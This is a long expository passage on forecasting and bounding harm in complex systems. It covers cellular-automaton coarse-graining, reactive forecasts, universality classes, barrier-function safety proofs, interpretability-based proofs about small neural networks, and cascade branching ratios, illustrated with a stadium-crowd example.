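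The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th for quality, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. Watts later wrote that a song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads.

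Anyone who knew how the market worked could have predicted that a few songs would become hits, that the ranked list would make the hits bigger, and that the worst songs would probably not be among them. These pattern predictions leave open which song will win. The researchers could measure how much the outcome varied only because they had eight worlds, whereas the manager of a stadium or a stock exchange sees one history. If that history is quiet, she cannot tell from the outcome alone whether quiet was nearly certain or one of many equally likely results. She needs either more runs or, as with the urn, an explanation from which she can calculate the distribution.

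### Calculations without a shortcut

The Game of Life is easy but slow to compute step by step, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many systems have no quicker method. To know the state of such a system after a million steps, a forecaster must work through all million or do an equally long calculation. Wolfram called this computational irreducibility and thought it explained why scientists have such trouble with complex systems.

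Much of the evidence concerns elementary cellular automata, which are simpler relatives of the Game of Life. Each consists of a row of cells that are lit or dark. Whether a cell is lit at the next step depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of states, and a rule assigns an outcome to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some of these rules produce rows that look random for as long as anyone has run them.

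Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a forecaster could do better if she gave up on the individual cells. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and kept only a summary of each block. Then they looked for a new rule that works on the summaries alone. Write F for one step of the original rule, G for one step of the new rule, and C for the act of summarising. They required that

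C(F^(Nt)(a)) = G^t(C(a))

for every starting row a and every number of steps t. In words, running the full system and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the simpler rule.

They found such a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether the other 16 lack one for some deep reason or whether a larger computer would have found it.

Rule 146 is a good example. A cell is lit at the next step if it and both its neighbours are lit now, or if exactly one of the three is lit and that one is a neighbour. The resulting pattern looks random, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found a very simple rule for blocks of three cells. They counted a block as lit only if all three of its cells were lit, and found that a block stays lit only if it and both neighbouring blocks are lit. Large lit patches therefore shrink steadily from the edges. A reader can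 confirm this by hand, because under rule 146 three adjacent cells can be lit only if those three and the cell on either side were all lit one step earlier. If the longest lit run in a row is 30 cells, we can be sure, without computing the rest of the row, that no run will be longer than 28 after one step, or longer than two after 14.

The result for rule 110 is weaker. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, this was the only one of the 256 rules that anyone had proved irreducible. One of its summaries is completely predictable, but it records only that the pattern dark, lit, dark, lit, dark never appears after the start. They call this trivial, and for most purposes it is. An engineer would need nothing else if that pattern were the harmful one, but the summary would not help her if the harm lay in some other pattern.

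In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld give a reason to expect summaries to exist quite generally. For blocks of four cells, the table showing what each combination of three blocks turns into has 4,096 entries of four bits each, or 16,384 bits, but the eight bits of the original rule generate all of it. A table containing so little information must be full of regularities, and they suggest that these make a summary possible. When they tested large numbers of randomly chosen rules, the share they could summarise approached 100% as the blocks grew. This is numerical evidence, not a proof, and the simplest of their tests looked only for patterns that never recur, as in rule 110.

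They also found that many rules allow several different summaries. The observer can choose among these but can't add her own. Similarly, an engineer may want to know where each child in her crowd is, but without tracking everybody she may be able to follow only the number of people on the concourse and the rate at which they arrive.

In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) goes further and attributes irreducibility to our failure to find the relevant variables. His example is the air in a room, where the motion of the molecules is as complex as it could be, but pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple gas law pV = nRT. The example is good, but the conclusion is too strong. Sixteen of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules have no known summary, and the predictable summary of rule 110 contains almost no information. We need to find out for each system whether the relevant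 variables exist.

### Forecasts that people react to

Boffetta and colleagues assume that an outside observer studies the system, which lets them set aside what they call the problem of self-prediction. People who forecast traffic, markets or crowds often can't make this assumption, because the people whose behavior they forecast hear the forecast.

Suppose that 1,000 drivers choose each morning between a north road and a south road, and that a radio station announces a forecast, x, of how many will take the north road. If f(x) is the number who take it after hearing the forecast, the forecast is correct only when f(x) = x. If the drivers mildly avoid crowds, so that f(x) = 750 − x/2, the station can announce 500 and be right. But suppose that they all go south when the forecast is above 500 and all go north otherwise. Then f(x) is always 0 or 1,000 and never equals x, so every forecast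 the station broadcasts will be wrong, even though it knows exactly how the drivers decide. It could still make a correct forecast if it didn't announce it.

The station might report the previous day's count instead of a forecast. With the mild reaction, a count of 600 leads to 450 the next day, then 525, then about 488, gradually approaching 500. With a stronger reaction, f(x) = 1,000 − x, the count alternates between 600 and 400 forever. If the drivers react even more strongly, the swings grow until all 1,000 drivers are on the same road.

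Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, describes the same effect in groups of intelligent agents. The agents anticipate one another's moves and keep adjusting to each other's changing strategies, so the group's behaviour begins to oscillate. He concludes that instability is inherent in any collective of adaptive agents. But the drivers' oscillation dies out when they react mildly, which suggests a more qualified conclusion. Someone who can measure how strongly people react may therefore be able to tell whether a system will settle, even if she can't forecast the count on a given day. She has to keep measuring, because people who learn may change how they react.

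Crutchfield gives the example of portfolio insurance, a suspected cause of the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. Investors using this technique limit their losses by selling as prices fall, and computers did some of the selling automatically. The technique makes sense for one investor, but when many use it at once, their sales push prices down further and set off more sales.

The safest claims about people who react to forecasts are those that hold whatever the people decide. No more than 1,000 cars will take the north road, so a bridge that can carry 1,000 cars won't be overloaded, regardless of what the radio announces. The limit of 900 people on the concourse is almost as safe a claim because it doesn't depend on what the spectators believe. But it does depend on the stewards shutting the doors, and they may be slower to do so if they hear that the concourse is safe.

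Sornette thinks that forecasters of such systems should work more like doctors. A doctor can't name the day a patient will fall ill, but can recognise the signs that illness is becoming likely. He writes that a system near a threshold recovers more slowly from shocks and its fluctuations grow. He reports that his group gave warnings before the peak of the American housing market in 2006 and before major falls in Chinese shares. He does not mention how many warnings were false, which anyone acting on them would need to know. He also describes growing fluctuations as a universal sign of an approaching transition, but reports that price fluctuations were often stable or falling before the great financial crashes. A warning sign that works in one system may be absent in another, so an engineer has to know which systems hers resembles.

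### Why the details may not matter

*Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) begins with rainbows. Raindrops differ in size and shape from one shower to the next, yet rainbows always have the same pattern of spacing and brightness. Explaining why a particular rainbow looks as it does might require describing the drops in that shower, but explaining why all rainbows look alike requires showing that most facts about the drops make no difference.

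The standard example in physics is the critical point of a fluid. In a sealed kettle, liquid water and steam can exist side by side up to a temperature of 647 kelvin. Above that there is only one kind of fluid. As the temperature T approaches the critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and steam shrinks according to

density difference ∝ ε^β,

where ε measures how far T is from the critical temperature. Experiments give β ≈ 0.35 for both carbon dioxide and xenon. Fluids with quite different molecules share this exponent, and within experimental error so do magnets, if one replaces the difference in density with the strength of the magnetisation. In all these systems, halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the quantity to about 78% of what it was.

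Physicists place such systems in the same universality class, a group of systems that differ in detail but share the same large-scale behaviour. Batterman's definition emphasises stability. If we imagine gradually changing the forces between the particles until one member of the class has turned into another, the exponent stays the same throughout. A change in dimension, however, can change the exponent. In a model of a magnet that is effectively two-dimensional, β is 1/8, so it belongs to a different class.

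*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) uses this idea to explain how we can learn about a real system from a crude model. Its main example is the lattice gas, a model of a fluid in which particles hop along a grid of hexagons in one of six directions and turn by 60 degrees when they collide head-on. No real fluid works this way, but when averaged over thousands of particles, the model reproduces the flow of a real liquid through a pipe, which is fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

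According to Batterman and Rice, the lattice gas model explains how water flows because physicists can show that the differences between the model and water are irrelevant to the flow, not because the model resembles water. They show this by renormalisation, a procedure much like Israeli and Goldenfeld's. They replace each small block of particles with a single average particle, adjust the scale, and repeat. Each round removes more detail. Systems that end up in the same final state, which further rounds leave unchanged, form a universality class. In every fluid in the lattice gas's class, particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve the number of particles and their total momentum, and no direction is special.

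Flocks provide an example closer to crowds. Rice (2022), in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, discusses a model that the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. Points move across a plane, all at the same constant speed. At each step, every point takes the average direction of the points within a distance r of it, plus a small random error:

new direction = average direction of neighbours + noise.

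The magnitude of the points' average velocity, divided by their common speed, measures how closely their directions align. It is near 0 if they move in random directions and 1 if they all move the same way. When the noise is low and the points are sparse, they form small groups that move in different directions. When the noise is low and the points are dense, they all turn in one direction. Someone who knows the density and the noise can forecast that the points will align, but not which direction they will take.

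Scientists have applied the model to bacteria, insects, fish, birds and people. The pattern does not depend on how the individuals get their energy, or on whether each one follows everybody within a certain distance or a fixed number of neighbours. Rice reports three conditions for belonging to the class: the individuals propel themselves and align with those nearby, their number stays constant, and the common direction arises spontaneously instead of being built in.

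### Do minimal models explain anything?

The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2015 that if the lattice gas explains the behaviour of water because both belong to the same class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, yet scientists don't explain the model by citing water. He also argued that belonging to the same class is a feature the model and water share, so Batterman and Rice still rely on the view they reject. He saw no need to explain why fluids have the three shared properties, just as an explanation that cites a symmetry can be complete without explaining where the symmetry comes from.

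In *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, McKenna replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They are asking why so many different systems flow in the same way, not why the water in a particular pipe flows as it does. The demonstration that the differences between these systems are irrelevant explains the pattern, and neither the lattice gas model nor the water explains the other. Without that demonstration, McKenna argues, we could use the lattice gas to calculate a flow, but we wouldn't know whether its agreement with real fluids was a coincidence, or how far to trust it in engineering.

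Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, objects that renormalisation shows only that the details are irrelevant, not why. He thinks we don't need to know why. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. That explains the rolling even if we cannot say why such different things are round, or why their colour has no effect. He thinks the lattice gas explains the flow of water because it correctly represents the few properties the flow depends on. Physicists use renormalisation to discover those properties.

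McKenna's reply answers the complaint about water explaining the model, but it creates a problem for anyone making a safety claim. An explanation of why many systems behave alike helps an engineer responsible for one stadium only if her stadium is one of those systems, and the explanation doesn't show whether it is. Povich's view leads to the same problem, because the engineer would have to show that her crowd has the few properties that matter.

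### How to tell that a system belongs to the class

Resemblance is a poor guide to whether two systems belong to the same class. Povich points out that liquid crystals flow but do not belong to the same class as water. Their molecules are often rod-shaped, which gives the fluid a preferred direction, so the usual equations of flow fail unless one adds terms for it. Researchers could learn this only by studying liquid crystals, not by renormalising the lattice gas.

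Even experts who know every rule of a system can misjudge its class, because two systems can agree on every quantity measured so far and still differ on the next one. In one family of models that Rice describes, grains fall one at a time onto a grid, and a site that holds too many topples onto its neighbours, sometimes starting an avalanche. The rules of the original model fix where the toppling grains go. In 1991 the physicist S. S. Manna proposed a version in which they go to randomly chosen neighbours, and expected it to belong to the same class. Four years later, two other physicists compared more of the exponents and concluded that it did not.

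Checking the conditions for membership directly is better. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* (Rice, 2020) lists them for a class that includes some models of growing bacterial colonies. Growth at each point must depend only on the neighbouring points. Large valleys in the growing edge must fill quickly. The speed of growth must depend nonlinearly on the local slope. The random disturbances must soon become unrelated to one another, and very large ones must be extremely rare. A biologist could test most of these conditions on a real colony. The rarity of very large disturbances is the hardest to establish, because a short series of observations will probably contain none whether or not they are possible.

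The stadium crowd fails such a check for the flocking model. The spectators on the concourse move in the same direction because they are heading for the stairs, not because they are copying one another. Scientists have applied the model to people, and it may be right for a crowd wandering about a square, but it would be a mistake to use it for the concourse just because both crowds consist of people.

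If the engineer does establish membership, she knows the behaviour that the class shares, but often not the numbers she needs. Water and carbon dioxide have the same exponent, but their critical temperatures are 647 and 304 kelvin. An engineer designing a pressure vessel needs the critical temperature of the fluid it will hold, and she can't get it from the class. Similarly, the theory of flocking predicts that a population will start moving in the same direction once it is dense enough, but someone has to measure the required density for each population.

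Details that physicists can ignore when explaining one behaviour can still matter to another. For example, how strong people are doesn't affect whether they move in the same direction, but it greatly affects whether they survive being pushed against a railing. Some of the shared behaviour also appears only in the limit of very large systems, or in averages over many runs, whereas a safety claim has to cover a few thousand people on one evening.

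Membership can also end while the system is running, if one of the properties it depends on changes. Xu and colleagues observe that a marked change in a system's predictability often accompanies a change in its surroundings or internal organisation. Natural disasters, for example, alter how predictable people's movements are. If the counts at the stadium doors suddenly become harder or easier to forecast, the engineer has a reason to check whether her explanation still applies. Easier forecasts may mean that the crowd is so packed that people have little choice about where they go.

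## Proving limits from a system's structure

An engineer can sometimes use the rules for how her system changes over time to derive the numbers that its universality class doesn't give. If she can prove that those rules never take the system from a normal starting state to a harmful one, she has a bound.

### Invariant sets and barrier functions

An invariant set is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves. If the system starts in such a set and every harmful state lies outside it, no harm can occur. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) contrasts this with stability, where the goal is to drive the system to a particular point or set. The system can move anywhere within an invariant set.

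The usual way to prove that harm is out of reach is to find a barrier function, which assigns a number B(x) to every state x. It has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state
- dB/dt ≤ 0 along every path

No path leads from a starting state to an unsafe one. Along such a path, B would have to rise from zero or less to more than zero, but under the third condition B never rises.

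The third condition looks as though it requires knowing the paths, but it doesn't. If the system follows the rule dx/dt = f(x), then

dB/dt = ∇B(x) · f(x),

where ∇B(x) lists the slopes of B in each direction. The right-hand side depends only on the current state. The engineer can check its sign by algebra for all states at once, without working out where any of them leads.

She can even let B rise in places, as long as it doesn't rise at the boundary where B = 0. This is roughly Nagumo's theorem, but the condition isn't enough if B has zero slope at the boundary. Suppose a trolley rolls to the right at one metre per second and must not pass x = 0. If she chooses B = x³, then dB/dt = 3x², which is zero at the boundary. B meets the condition, but the trolley still rolls past x = 0. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) avoids this by requiring the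 function to have a non-zero slope wherever its value is zero.

Control engineers usually turn the function upside down and write h for a quantity that is positive in safe states. On the concourse, h could be the room left, 900 − N, where N is the number of people there. Suppose the stadium replaces its doors with turnstiles and sets them to admit at most h/3 people a minute. With 300 people on the concourse they admit 200 a minute, as the doors did. With 600 they admit 100, and with 840 only 20. Even if the stairs block completely, h shrinks by no more than a third of itself per minute, so

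h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−t/3),

which never reaches zero. The earlier limit of 900 people depended on stewards who shut the doors within three minutes of a blockage. This one needs nobody to notice the blockage, but the turnstiles must count correctly and slow down when they should.

*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes controlled invariance from forward invariance. A set has controlled invariance if some way of running the turnstiles would keep the system inside it. It has forward invariance under a particular controller if that controller keeps the system inside it. A safety case needs forward invariance because it has to cover the turnstile controller the stadium actually has.

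### A bound on a chaotic system

The Lorenz system, whose forecasts fail after a few time units, is a good test of the method. Its equations are

dx/dt = σ(y − x),
dy/dt = ρx − y − xz,
dz/dt = xy − βz,

with σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Take as a candidate function the squared distance from the point (0, 0, σ + ρ), which is (0, 0, 38):

V = x² + y² + (z − σ − ρ)².

Half its rate of change is x(dx/dt) + y(dy/dt) + (z − σ − ρ)(dz/dt). Once we substitute the equations, the terms in xyz cancel and so do the terms in xy, which leaves

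½ dV/dt = −σx² − y² − βz² + β(σ + ρ)z.

The products xz and xy, without which the system could not be chaotic, have dropped out. Three of the remaining terms reduce V and grow with the square of the distance. The last can increase V, but it grows only in proportion to z, so far from the centre it loses. With the numbers filled in, the expression becomes

½ dV/dt = 962.7 − 10x² − y² − (8/3)(z − 19)².

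So V falls everywhere outside the ellipsoid on which the right-hand side is zero. V can rise inside the ellipsoid, so a path may leave it. We therefore take a larger boundary, the smallest ball centred at (0, 0, 38) that contains the ellipsoid. Its radius is 39.25, the distance from the centre to the farthest points of the ellipsoid, which have x = 0 and z = 7.6. V always falls outside this ball, so no path can leave it, and every path that starts outside is drawn into it, at least in the limit. Once the system is inside, z can never exceed 38 + 39.25 = 77.25. If z = 80 were the harmful level, a system inside the ball would never reach it.

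*A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems* (2024) finds the same radius by computer, for a system where an earlier general formula had given 101.33. Other functions give regions of other shapes. One in *Automatic Generation of Bounds for Polynomial Systems* (2017) leads to an ellipsoid around (0, 0, 56). Its limit on z, about 114, is looser than the ball's, but its limit on x, 34.6, is tighter. An engineer worried about x reaching 36 would choose the ellipsoid, or could use both regions, since a state that lies in two invariant sets stays in both.

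More complicated functions can give even tighter bounds for the same system. *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimisation* (2018) uses polynomials of degree six to show that the system's long-run behaviour fits in a ball of radius 32.70 centred at z = 29.96, so z eventually stays below about 62.7.

Finding a suitable function can take a long computer search and sometimes luck. An assessor only needs to check the function, which is much easier, as the Lorenz calculation shows. The method also extends to systems with more than three variables. *On long-term boundedness of Galerkin models* (2013) applies it to simplified models of the flow behind a cylinder.

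### Bounds on a probability

Many systems have some randomness in them, and then it may be impossible to rule harm out completely. The barrier function needs different conditions. Let B be at least 0 in every state and at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose also that, whatever has happened so far, B rises on average by at most c in the next step. Then

P(harm within T steps) ≤ B(start) + cT.

The proof uses the value of B when harm first occurs, or after T steps if it doesn't. The average of this value is at most B(start) + cT. B is at least 1 if harm occurred and at least 0 otherwise, so the average is also at least the probability of harm.

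Here is an invented example. Each minute, the queue at the head of the stairs grows by one group of people with probability 0.2. Otherwise it shrinks by one group, or stays empty if it was empty already. A queue of ten groups would be dangerous. For a queue of n groups, take

B(n) = 4^(n − 10),

which equals 1 when n is 10. If the queue has between one and nine groups, the average value of B a minute later is 0.2 × 4B + 0.8 × B/4 = B, so there is no rise at all. From an empty queue, B rises on average by 0.6 × 4^(−10), or about 0.00000057. That is c. If the queue starts empty, the chance that it becomes dangerous within an hour is at most

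4^(−10) + 60c ≈ 0.000035,

or about one in 28,000.

Unlike the calculation for carbon atoms, this one doesn't require independence. People can affect one another to any degree, as long as the average rise in B stays within the limit in every state of the queue.

The guarantee weakens over time, and in the example the bound passes 1 after about 1.7 million minutes, a little over three years of continuous operation, after which it rules nothing out. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) uses bounds of this kind for a fixed period. If c is zero, the chance that harm ever occurs is at most B(start). This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) applies to the same problem.

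Proofs about random systems can also be wrong in subtle ways. Some engineers use a barrier function that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, while others use one that is zero there. According to *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023), only the first kind keeps a system safe with probability one when noise acts on it continuously.

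### Robots that don't collide

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, used barrier functions to keep a group of robots from colliding. Each robot already has a controller that tells it where to go. Their method leaves that controller in place and changes its commands only when it has to, and then as little as possible. If u₀ is the command the robot was about to follow, the computer looks for the command u that minimises

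‖u − u₀‖²

while keeping every pair of robots inside the safe set.

The safe set has to take speed into account as well as distance, because a robot cannot stop at once. Consider two robots heading straight for each other with a closing speed v, which can slow down at rates a₁ and a₂. They need a gap of at least

v² / (2(a₁ + a₂)).

If they are closing at two metres per second and each can brake at one metre per second squared, they need a one-metre gap to stop in time. A state in which they are half a metre apart at that speed counts as unsafe, even though they haven't touched, because they can no longer avoid a collision.

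Wang and colleagues prove that the robots will not collide even if some are more agile than others. They tested the method in simulation and on four real robots, a Magellan Pro and three smaller Kheperas. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where researchers can remotely run their own programs on a swarm of small robots. The operators cannot know what the next program will make the robots do, so they rely on the barrier, which checks the commands more than 30 times a second. In one demonstration, ten robots safely swapped places. The guarantee covers all 45 pairs of robots without a forecast of where any robot will be.

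The proof assumes that the robots can accelerate and brake at the rates used in the equations. If the floor is slippery and the two robots in the example can brake only half as hard, they need two metres instead of the calculated one. With only one metre, they would hit each other at about 1.4 metres per second.

A robot also has to measure the distance and speed of its neighbours, because the gap depends on both. A ten-centimetre error in the distance uses up ten centimetres of the margin. In the distributed version of the method, a robot starts without a model of how its neighbours move and estimates the parameters itself. If it overestimates how hard a neighbour can brake, it will keep too little distance. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) extends the approach to uncertainty, and its certificates are probabilistic,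 as its title indicates.

The guarantee is also limited to collisions. Ten robots that never move would satisfy it, so if the robots are carrying medicine around a hospital, someone has to show separately that they arrive.

### Does a better explanation give a tighter bound?

The Lorenz proof depends on understanding why the system stays bounded, which is that the products cancel and damping dominates far from the origin. This suggests that a better explanation should lead to a better bound. Researchers have tested this on trained neural networks, whose rules are completely known, but someone can read every number in a network and still have little idea why it gives the answers it does.

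The first study, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), used very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to give the largest. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. They then wrote 102 strategies for proving by computer that a network's accuracy was at least a given figure, and checked the approach on 604 more networks that read sequences of other lengths.

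There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. To reduce the work, the researchers had to know how the network finds the largest number. They found that it gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in size, and then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This let them show that they could check only sequences with at most three different numbers and infer the rest.

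| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid most of those checks | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding up quantities that vary together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is looser by less than five percentage points. The third is shorter still, but its bound is much looser. The first proof, which contains no explanation, therefore gives the tightest bound. Explanation reduced the computation needed, which matters because nobody can try every input to a large language model.

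Better explanations seemed to give tighter bounds when the proofs were equally long. Some of the shorter proofs treat the weight as depending only on the size of a number. This is nearly true of all the networks, and those that came closer to it tended to have tighter bounds. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, how close a network came accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds. Gross and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems fair for one simple task.

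Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found stronger evidence. They trained 100 networks to work out the result of two successive shuffles of five objects. They could not derive a useful bound on accuracy from two previously published explanations of how such networks do this. Their own explanation, which fills in details the others left out, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and computing the bound took about a third as long as trying every input.

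For roughly half of the networks, the guarantee was close to zero. When the researchers looked inside these networks, they found that many did not work as the explanation said, which they might have missed without the failed proofs. They warn, though, that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the person who turned it into a proof may have been too pessimistic at some step.

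### Errors that accumulate

An explanation of a network always leaves small irregularities unexplained, and these look like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst effect they could have. Gross and colleagues tried to save work by simplifying several parts of a network separately. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless.

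A formula in *BlockCert* (2025) shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a network passes its data through n blocks in turn, that our account of each block is off by at most ε, and that each block magnifies an incoming error at most L times. When these figures are the same for every block, the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

With ten blocks and ε = 0.01, this is 0.1 if L is 1, but 10.2 if L is 2. With thirty blocks and L = 2, it exceeds ten million. In practice many errors cancel, but a proof can use that only if someone can explain why. For real language models, *BlockCert* assumes the limit on magnification and measures the errors on a set of test prompts, so it does not claim a guarantee for all inputs.

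Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained a type of layer that earlier studies of the same small networks had left as a black box, and bounded its error without running it on every input. People had to write these proofs by hand for each task, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. It shows how one could in principle build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into separate features. In a language model of 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model.

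Other papers make narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits, which are smaller networks inside a network, and proves that they stay faithful to the whole. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks statements about individual circuits and says it does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still describes both compact proofs and provable circuit discovery as confined to small models.

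Gross and colleagues had suggested studying what typically happens instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their study, has since done this. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), by the centre's researchers, calculates how a spread of inputs changes as it passes through each layer of a simple network, without running any particular input. With about as much computation as 5,700 trial runs, the method could estimate the probability of events about a hundred times too rare to show up in that many trials, with a typical error of less than 30%.

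That would be very useful for safety, but the result applies to wide networks with random weights, and the researchers leave trained networks as an open problem. An estimate is also weaker than a bound, because the method could give an estimate of one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand. Even small trained networks remain hard to explain. For example, the centre's collection *AlgZoo* consists of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

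### Where the proofs fail

A proof about equations covers the real system only if the equations are right. In the queue example, suppose that a group joins with probability 0.3 each minute instead of 0.2. The same steps then give a bound for one hour of about one in 190, instead of one in 28,000. The original proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this queue. An engineer who isn't sure of the probability should prove her bound for the highest value she considers credible, and then keep counting the groups.

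Inputs that nobody modelled are a separate danger, and how much they matter depends on what they do. Suppose an outside disturbance changes dx/dt in the Lorenz system by up to 10 in either direction. Far out, the damping still outweighs the disturbance, and the radius of the ball grows from 39.25 to at most 39.31. We need to know only how strong the disturbance can be, not its timing or direction. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops barrier functions for disturbances like this one.

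Suppose instead that an unnoticed feedback loop adds 11x to dx/dt. The term −10x² in the calculation becomes +x². V then increases over time even at points arbitrarily far out along the x-axis, so the proof fails. The system might still be bounded, but we would need another proof to know. A modest disturbance with a known maximum only reduces the safety margin a little, while a missing connection between the parts can invalidate the whole argument. The robot example has the same weakness. If a person walks onto the floor, no constraint keeps the robots away from her, because the safe set is defined only in terms of robots.

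A bound may also be correct but too loose to use. If harm in the Lorenz system began at z = 70, the ball of radius 39.25 wouldn't rule it out, since it allows z to reach 77. The polynomial of degree six shows that z doesn't reach 77 in the long run, though the system may have to settle down first. An assessor who sees only the weaker proof should conclude that the engineer hasn't shown the system is safe, not that it is dangerous.

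Unlike a mathematician studying the Lorenz equations, the engineer can also change the system. If 900 people on the concourse is too many, she can set the turnstiles to admit a third of (700 − N) per minute, and the same proof gives a limit of 700, as long as no more than 700 are there when she starts. People then wait longer at the turnstiles. Some systems cannot be changed this way, or have parts that will occasionally fail whatever she does. For those, she needs a limit on how far the first failure can spread.

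## Bounding how far a failure spreads

Someone trips on a stadium's stairs after a match and knocks over one or two others, who may knock over more. The stadium's engineer can't stop people from tripping or predict who will, but she may still be able to show that each trip will bring down only a few people. To do this, she needs the branching ratio, k, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes.

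### From one fall to the total

If one person falls, k others fall on average as a direct result. Each of them brings down another k, which adds k² falls, then k³, and so on. Including the first person, the expected total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k),

provided that k is below 1. That comes to 2 falls at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and only the number of people on the stairs keeps the total finite. The formula doesn't require people to fall independently. As with the barrier function for the queue, it is enough that the average never exceeds k, whatever has happened so far.

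A low average can hide a rare disaster. With an expected total of 2, all we can conclude about 100 or more falls is that their probability is at most 2%. The engineer can say much more if the number of people each fall brings down follows a Poisson distribution, which is the usual pattern when many bystanders each have a small chance of being hit. Suppose she lists the people who fell and works down the list, adding at the bottom whoever each person knocked over. The list can run past s names only if the first s people knocked over at least s others between them. That number has a mean of ks, and a standard inequality for the Poisson distribution gives

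P(more than s falls) ≤ e^(−as), where a = k − 1 − ln k.

The probability therefore falls exponentially with s, but near k = 1 the rate a is only about (1 − k)²/2. Halving the distance between k and 1 makes the tail about four times as long. The table gives the probabilities themselves, which are lower than the bound.

| k | Expected total | a | More than 100 falls | More than 1,000 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
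| 0.5 | 2 | 0.19 | 1 in 70 billion | Practically never |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0054 | 1.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00005 | 7% | 1.7% |

At k = 1 the exponential decline disappears, and the probability of a total of exactly s shrinks only as s^(−3/2). *Crossover Behaviour In Driven Cascades* (2013) derives this result for a broad family of cascades. In an unlimited crowd, about one fall in 125 would bring down more than 10,000 people. Above k = 1, most cascades die out early and the rest take down a large part of the system, a pattern that *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes for power cuts.

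The table depends heavily on the Poisson assumption. Suppose that 999 falls in 1,000 bring down nobody else, but one in 1,000 breaks a railing and brings down 500 people. The branching ratio is still 0.5 and the expected total is still 2, but the chance that more than 100 people fall is now at least one in 1,000, rather than one in 70 billion. An engineer who knows only the average needs an explanation of how falls spread before she can use the table.

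The model also ignores the size of the system. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) notes that branching theory gives some probability to more failures than there are parts. This usually makes the bound too cautious, because a part that has already failed cannot fail again. For a simple model of a power grid, *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) gives an exact formula that accounts for the number of lines.

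### Parts of different kinds

A power grid contains lines and also the computers that control them, and each can bring down the other. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) handles such cases by giving each pair of types its own distribution, so n types need n² of them. The averages form a matrix M. Here is an invented one:

| | A failed line causes | A failed computer causes |
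|---|---|---|
| Further lines | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Further computers | 0.9 | 0.5 |

After many stages, each stage multiplies the number of failures by the largest eigenvalue of M, which takes the place of k. For this matrix it is 0.5 + √(0.4 × 0.9) = 1.1, so a cascade can keep growing. The line engineers, who count only lines, find a branching ratio of 0.5 and think they are safe. The computer engineers find the same for computers. Both have measured correctly, but neither team looked at the 0.4 and 0.9, which measure how failures spread between lines and computers and which raise the eigenvalue above 1.

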